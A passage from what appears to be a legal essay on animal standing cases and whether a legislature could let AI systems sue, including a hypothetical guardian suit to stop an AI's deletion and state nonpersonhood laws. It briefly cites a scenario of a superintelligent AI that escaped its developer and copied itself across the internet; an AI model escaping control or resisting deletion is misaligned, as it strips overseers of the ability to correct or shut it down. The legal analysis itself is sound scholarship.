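Smith's other, practical objection was that an animal cannot choose its lawyer, approve a settlement or drop a case, so whoever sues in its name can pursue their own aims. PETA's conduct in Naruto's case was an example. After an oral argument that the judges thought had gone badly for it, PETA settled with Slater, who agreed to give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities protecting the macaques' habitat. Both then asked the court to dismiss the appeal and erase the ruling against Naruto, although Naruto, the plaintiff, was not a party to the settlement. The panel refused, writing that PETA seemed to be using the macaque as an "unwitting pawn". It suspected PETA of trying to avoid an unfavourable precedent.

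Smith added that a bad representative can do lasting damage, because a final judgment stops the real party from bringing the same claim again. He also doubted that anyone knows what a macaque wants. Courts presume that a prisoner wants freedom and that a child wants to keep an inheritance, but it is unclear whether a monkey wants a copyright or would accept the duty to pay tax on the royalties.

Liebman, who was lead counsel for a neglected horse called Justice in a suit against the horse's former owner, replies that courts already appoint guardians for plaintiffs who cannot instruct a lawyer. He thinks they could do the same for animals by reading the existing rules generously or using their inherent powers, and that legislators could write new rules with safeguards against abuse. He thinks the need is real because prosecutors and regulators leave many animal-protection laws unenforced,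 especially against companies. Hooker is less sure of that, and points to the Department of Agriculture's unannounced inspections of laboratories and exhibitors. The Federalist Society's *Do Animals (or Humans Claiming to Represent Them) Have Constitutional Standing* (2018), by the lawyer Andrew Varcoe, suggests that wildlife regulations might help more than a copyright suit if photographers are harassing macaques.

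Smith's doubts about what animals want are most convincing in a case like Naruto's, since copyright presumably means nothing to a macaque. They are less convincing for whales, because we can know that a haemorrhage is bad for a whale without knowing what it wants. His worry about self-serving advocates applies to both cases, but it is a reason to control who may represent an animal, for example by certifying groups in advance, as Burke proposed. It does not show that the animal was not injured. Bea drew much the same line when he agreed with Smith on policy but added that judges are not a legislature.

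### How far Congress can go

Since 2004 the Supreme Court has decided three cases that bear on what a statute authorising animal suits could achieve, though none involved animals. One removed an obstacle, and the other two made it harder to sue over a statutory violation alone.

*Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) was a false-advertising dispute between a printer company and a maker of parts for refurbished toner cartridges. The Court held that whether Congress has authorised a particular plaintiff to sue is an ordinary question of statutory interpretation. It called the label "statutory standing" misleading because the question does not affect jurisdiction. It also held that judges may not refuse to hear a claim Congress has created merely because they think it prudent to refuse. Fletcher had noted in *Cetacean Community* that where a plaintiff's injury was debatable, the Supreme Court sometimes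 demanded a clear statement from Congress as a matter of "prudence". After *Lexmark*, a judge who thought animal suits unwise could not refuse one that Congress had clearly authorised unless the judge found a problem under Article III.

*Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) concerned a website whose profile of Thomas Robins wrongly described him as married, well off and employed. He sued under a statute that requires companies to follow procedures for keeping such reports accurate. The Court said that a statutory right to sue does not by itself give a plaintiff an injury in fact. Congress can let people sue over real harms that courts had not previously recognised, and judges should take its view of what counts as harm seriously. But a company can break a procedural rule without harming anyone, and then nobody has standing to sue. The Court sent the case back because the appeals court had not properly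 considered whether Robins's injury was concrete.

The Court went further in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court held that those people had standing to seek damages. The other 6,332 had no standing to sue over their alerts, which had stayed in the bureau's files, even though Congress had given them a right to sue. Congress cannot create an injury just by declaring that there is one. Physical and financial harms easily count as concrete injuries, but for less tangible harms the Court looks for a close resemblance to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised.

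An animal-suit statute would therefore work best for animals with physical injuries. Shooting a protected animal, for example, does it plainly concrete harm. The whales' claims would have needed more care because Sinkin was complaining about skipped procedures. Even with such a statute, he would have had to connect those omissions to sonar that was injuring whales or about to injure them.

Liebman relies on the *TransUnion* remark about physical harm, and argues that an injury is no less tangible because an animal suffers it. Opponents could use the same case, since courts have traditionally treated harm to an animal as a reason for its owner to sue. Smith had already appealed to history in 2018. But the Court used history mainly to test intangible harms, and bodily injury has long been a basis for lawsuits. The Court has not considered whether the body has to be human.

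### Outside the Ninth Circuit

Liebman counts at least 35 American cases that named animals as plaintiffs or sought habeas corpus for them. No other federal appeals court seems to have directly accepted or rejected the Ninth Circuit's view, and the district courts have mostly avoided the question. In 2001 a judge in Washington, D.C. said that naming a beluga whale population as a plaintiff was a "beau geste" with no legal significance.

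In a later case in the same court, PETA sued in the name of 30 barn owls that Johns Hopkins University was using in brain experiments, and challenged the exclusion of such birds from the Animal Welfare Act. PETA (2022) reported that the court had dismissed the suit for lack of standing, because owls are not "persons" and nobody could act as their next friend. Bea had also refused to accept a next friend for an animal, but he went on to consider the animal's own standing. Smith thought Naruto's suit should have ended at the next-friend question, as the owls' suit did.

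*Horses of Cumberland Island v. Haaland* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, is more favourable to animal suits, but only in a footnote. The island's feral horses, several people and two equine organisations sued federal and state officials over the herd's malnutrition and disease. When the judge introduced the horses as plaintiffs, she cited the Eleventh Circuit's 1998 turtle case and described that court as accepting that the turtles and the two women "collectively had standing". That wording leaves open whether the turtles had standing themselves, because the women may have been the only ones who did. The judge dismissed the horses' case on other grounds.

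State courts do not have to follow Article III, but they have been no more willing to let animals sue. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled that five zoo elephants lacked standing to seek habeas corpus because an elephant is not a person.

The ruling that sounds most favourable to animals came from a federal court in Ohio and concerned hippopotamuses in Colombia descended from the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar's private herd. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, wanted testimony from experts in the United States for a Colombian lawsuit in the hippos' name. A federal statute lets "any interested person" request evidence for a foreign proceeding. On 15 October 2021 the court granted an application in the name of the "Community of Hippopotamuses Living in the Magdalena River", and the Fund announced that an American court had recognised animals as legal persons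 for the first time.

Liebman, a former director of litigation at the group, thinks that announcement overstated the order. The court implicitly treated the hippos as interested persons, but it did not discuss whether an animal can be one. It also did not have to decide whether the hippos could bring their own claim in an American court, since their lawsuit was in Colombia and they were only asking for evidence. The order has the same weakness as the palila remark, and it binds no other court because it came from a trial court.

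## Do these cases show that a legislature could give AI systems standing?

These cases partly support the idea that a legislature could. In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff does not fail Article III merely because it isn't human, and it is hard to see why software would differ from whales in this respect. But an AI system would still need an injury of its own, and the animal cases are much less helpful in showing that it has one.

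### Meltzer's argument

*Can AI Sue in Federal Court?* (Meltzer, 2020), which a Justice Department lawyer wrote in a personal capacity, is the most direct attempt to apply the cases to AI. Meltzer imagines an AI system that is self-aware, improves itself and surpasses human intelligence. It may have escaped from its developer and copied itself across the internet. Meltzer asks whether this system could sue and whether Congress should let it.

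Meltzer concluded from the whale and macaque rulings that there is "no barrier to AI establishing Article III standing". Like the animals in those cases, an AI system lacks a statute that lets it sue.

He thought Congress should pass such a statute, partly to improve humanity's chances of surviving in a world with superintelligent AI. Presumably a system that can take its disputes to court has less reason to settle them by force. He also argued that a sentient entity at least as intelligent as a human would deserve dignified treatment, including access to the legal system. The survival argument has no counterpart in the animal cases.

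Meltzer read Cetacean Community as finding that the whales had Article III standing. On the narrower and better reading, they would still have had to show an injury. His conclusion that there is no barrier to establishing standing holds if taken literally, because a plaintiff could face no such barrier and still fail to show an injury.

### Two kinds of legal person

Few writers on AI seem to have taken up these cases. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, mention both, but as a symptom rather than a precedent. They worry that the law will stop making sense as a whole when things it classifies as objects start behaving like persons. The palila remark is a small example of the strain: a court could not resist a pun about a bird, and later had to disown it. (They cite the 1979 district court ruling for the remark, which actually comes from the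 1988 appeal.)

Their distinction between two kinds of legal person is more useful here. A company is a fictional person, which exists because the law creates it, and a legislature can reshape or abolish it. A human being is a non-fictional person, who exists independently of the law and whom the law recognises because of what she is. On this view, when a country makes a river a legal person, the person is really an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the river itself.

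A legislature could do the same for an AI system by creating a kind of company around it, with power to sue on its behalf. The company, not the system, would then be the plaintiff. The legislature could instead recognise the system itself. Alexander and colleagues think today's systems should remain objects, but tentatively favour recognising some future systems that are sufficiently humanlike and distinct from one another.

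Fletcher's list of plaintiffs includes both fictional persons, such as companies and trusts, and human beings, such as infants and incompetent adults. Ships are harder to classify. Alexander and colleagues argue that suits against ships and cargo are only a way to reach owners who are absent or unknown, but the ship in Fletcher's example was making a claim as well as facing one. None of these plaintiffs is clearly a nonhuman suing purely for its own sake, as a whale or an AI system in Meltzer's scenario would be.

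### From whales to software

Little in Fletcher's reasoning depended on anything that whales have and software lacks. He relied on the text of Article III and on a list of plaintiffs, some of which have no feelings. A later panel could still decline to extend the rule to AI systems, because he was discussing suits in the name of an animal. He also started from the many statutes that already protect animals. As Alexander and colleagues point out, the law can protect an animal's welfare while still treating the animal as an object. AI systems mostly lack even that protection, so Congress would have to create both a right and permission to enforce it.

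Injury is the harder requirement to extend from animals to AI systems. Loud sonar can make a whale bleed, and bodily harm is clearly a concrete injury. If a server running an AI system burns down, the injured party is the server's owner. An AI system might conceivably suffer from being altered, overworked or deleted, but only if things can go well or badly for it. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, notes that researchers still disagree about whether artificial subjective experience is possible. Under *TransUnion*, Congress could not settle that question by declaring that AI systems suffer.

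Financial harm avoids this problem, because a plaintiff such as a company can lose money without feeling anything. In *Naruto v. Slater*, Judge Bea's panel accepted that the macaque had alleged an economic loss without asking whether he cared about royalties. *Naruto* is therefore a better precedent for an AI plaintiff than *Cetacean Community*.

It is also unclear what the plaintiff would be. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in files that can be duplicated. A company may run thousands of copies at once, each handling a different conversation. If the plaintiff is one running copy, it may exist for only a few minutes, and there could be billions of plaintiffs. If the plaintiff is the weights, shutting down one copy does not affect them. If the plaintiff is all the copies together, a court would have to decide when a loss to some members injures the group, the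 same difficulty that Burke's clause raised for animal populations. Meltzer's imagined system, which spreads copies of itself around the internet, would be an especially awkward plaintiff. Congress would have to define the plaintiff in the statute.

A legislature would also have to decide who speaks for the system. Even a chatbot that writes fluent English may need a guardian, because its developer shaped what it writes and may be able to retrain it to write something else. Its statement that it wants to keep running is therefore weak evidence that it has an interest in doing so. A whale cannot testify, but its wounds are evidence of harm that does not depend on what a defendant trained it to say. If the developer is the defendant, it should not choose the guardian. Judge Smith's worry about advocates who use an animal to pursue their own aims would be stronger here, because there is less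 independent evidence of what would benefit the client.

The comparison with companies supports Meltzer's argument because it shows that a plaintiff needs neither a body nor a mind, but it also weakens the argument because companies act through people and can pass their gains and losses on to them. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, rejects the analogy partly because a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to humans, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. He accepts that legislators could set up corporate structures for AI systems if they needed to. Such a structure is probably the easiest way to get an AI system's interests before a court, but it doesn't depend on the whale case, since it is already settled that companies can sue.

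### A worked example: money and deletion

Suppose Congress passes a statute about a single AI system called Alder, defined as a particular set of weights and a stored record of its past work. The statute makes Alder the owner of a $50,000 fund, which a trustee manages, and forbids the company that runs Alder from deleting it. A court-appointed guardian may sue in Alder's name to enforce both provisions. The trustee then spends $20,000 of the fund on himself, and the company announces that it will erase every copy of Alder on 1 March.

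The money claim meets the requirements for standing fairly easily. The missing $20,000 is a concrete loss that has already happened, and it is particular to Alder because the fund belongs to Alder. The trustee caused the loss, and an order to repay the money would remedy it. The statute gives Alder the right to sue. Courts don't ask companies what they need money for, which weakens the objection that Alder has no use for it. A stronger objection is that a company's losses usually leave some human poorer, whereas Alder's may not. Neither Ninth Circuit panel treated the lack of a human beneficiary as ruling out standing, so the claim would probably survive in the Ninth Circuit, though a court elsewhere might disagree.

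Most of the deletion claim is just as easy to establish. The threat is imminent because the company has set a date. The company would cause any injury, an order against deletion would prevent it, and the statute clearly authorises the suit. Standing therefore depends on whether erasing Alder would injure it.

The guardian would need to show that deletion closely resembles a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Killing is the obvious candidate, but deletion resembles it only if Alder has a life that matters to it, which nobody currently knows how to prove. Destroying property is physically closer, but the law treats that as an injury to the owner, and here the owner is the one deleting Alder. Perhaps the best comparison is with dissolving a company. A company can go to court to resist its own dissolution without having to show that it minds, although the people behind it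 do. The claim would be weaker still if Alder's owner kept a backup from which it could restore Alder the next day.

So the money claim is by far the stronger of the two. This is awkward for Meltzer's ethical argument, because if Alder is sentient, deleting it is surely more serious than stealing its savings.

A human plaintiff might have a better chance of stopping the deletion. A researcher whose unfinished project depends on Alder could lose months of work, and Congress could let her sue over that loss. Her position would be similar to that of Alan Ziegler, the zoologist whose standing made it unnecessary for the palila to have its own.

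### What Congress and the states have done

Without a statute like Alder's, an AI plaintiff in federal court would probably lose as the whales did. The general federal definition of "person", which Liebman quotes, covers individuals, companies, partnerships, associations and similar bodies, unless the context indicates otherwise, but it does not mention AI. A court that requires a statute to say plainly that animals can sue would be unlikely to read that definition as including software.

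In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Liebman reports, the D.C. Circuit held that an AI system cannot own the copyright in a work it creates because it is not an "author" under the Copyright Act. Like Naruto's defeat, the ruling was based on the wording of the statute. The court did not have to decide whether an AI system can sue, because the plaintiff, Stephen Thaler, was a human.

State legislatures have more freedom than Congress in one respect. Article III does not bind state courts, so a state could let AI systems bring state-law claims in its own courts without meeting the federal injury test, if its constitution allowed it. This power does not depend on *Cetacean Community*. An AI system suing under the state's statute in federal court would still have to meet the federal injury test.

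So far, the states that have acted have denied AI systems personhood. Idaho passed the first nonpersonhood statute in 2022. Liebman writes that its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned her colleagues about an orangutan with personhood and a planned Texas brothel whose robots would have workers' rights. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", which include humans, and she soon replaced it with a version that specified nonhuman animals and protected companies. The final text says that artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The provision is in the part of the Idaho Code on parties to lawsuits, so it bears directly on who can sue.

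Utah followed in 2024 with a law under which a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI and many other things, including weather. North Dakota often appears alongside these two states, but Liebman explains that its legislators removed the prohibition from their 2023 bill and enacted only a general definition of "person".

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states that had introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, had argued that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tennessee's governor signed a law excluding AI from legal personhood that spring, according to AI Law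 Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026), although The Regulatory Review still listed a Tennessee bill as pending in June. A Missouri House bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and exclude them from the definition of "person".

Ohio's proposal would go further by also barring AI systems from marrying, running a business or owning property (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The ban on property would undercut Alder's money claim if the claim depended on Ohio law, because an AI system cannot lose a fund it is not allowed to own.

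These laws are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal, so The Regulatory Review overstates their effect when it argues that they permanently close the question of AI personhood. Federal law also overrides conflicting state law, so Idaho could not stop Congress from letting AI systems bring federal claims in federal court. A state ban might still matter if Congress wrote a vague statute, because a judge could then decide an AI system's capacity to sue under the law of its home state, the rule Judge Wolf cited against Kama the dolphin.

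These laws also complicate the courts' usual advice that advocates for animals take their case to a legislature. Supporters of the Idaho and Utah laws relied on garbled or apocryphal stories, and Liebman thinks this is a reason for judges to decide some personhood questions themselves. This is a reasonable argument about common law, which judges develop through their own decisions, but it doesn't help a plaintiff who needs a federal statute.

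Public opinion seems to have been on the legislators' side, at least a few years ago. In a survey of American adults published by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter in 2021, only about a third of respondents would have let a sentient AI system sue, the lowest support for any group in the survey. The question assumed that the AI was sentient, so doubt about whether it had feelings cannot be the only reason most respondents were reluctant.

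### Should a legislature do it?

In *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood*, Sebo argues for extending legal personhood very widely. He thinks we should give some consideration to any being with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering morally. We already think this way about drunk driving, which is wrong even though any one trip will probably harm no one.

He then estimates the chance that many future AI systems will qualify as legal persons, using numbers he considers too sceptical. He supposes a one-in-four chance that only humans qualify. He divides the rest equally among strict and lenient versions of three theories, which base personhood on social contracts, on communities or on capacities such as sentience, so each version gets one in eight. He gives AI systems no chance of qualifying under the strict versions and a one-in-eight chance under each lenient one.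 The total is 3 × 1/8 × 1/8, or a little under 5%, which is far above his threshold. He concludes that if the law must classify everything as a person or a nonperson, it should count many such systems as persons.

The calculation gives a legislature a reason to take the interests of AI systems seriously, but it would not establish standing for any of them in court. A plaintiff has to prove its injury at trial like any other disputed fact, and a 5% chance that it can suffer is not enough. The argument also moves rather quickly from considering AI systems' interests to making them legal persons. Congress could restrict how companies treat AI systems and leave enforcement to a regulator, much as it does for laboratory animals. Sebo himself allows that a category between person and nonperson might be enough.

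He recognizes that a judge could not hear billions of chatbots one by one, and suggests hearing them together in "the ultimate class action lawsuit". Grouping the chatbots would save time, but each would still need a concrete injury to recover damages, as each class member did in *TransUnion*.

Chesterman agrees that most legal systems could give AI some form of personality, but he thinks that none has to and that, for now, none should. He expects companies to use AI persons to shield themselves from liability. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect damages from the car, which owns nothing. The law can already give effect to contracts that software makes for its users, without treating the software as a person. He also thinks that machines only simulate suffering and that no AI system has yet shown evidence of consciousness,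 though he would be willing to reconsider if one did.

He is probably too confident about consciousness. The Regulatory Review reports that Anthropic, which has more access to its own models than outsiders do, describes their moral status as "deeply uncertain". His warning about shields is stronger, but it mainly concerns AI systems as defendants. If a statute let Alder's guardian sue but left the company liable for whatever Alder did, the company could not use Alder to avoid liability.
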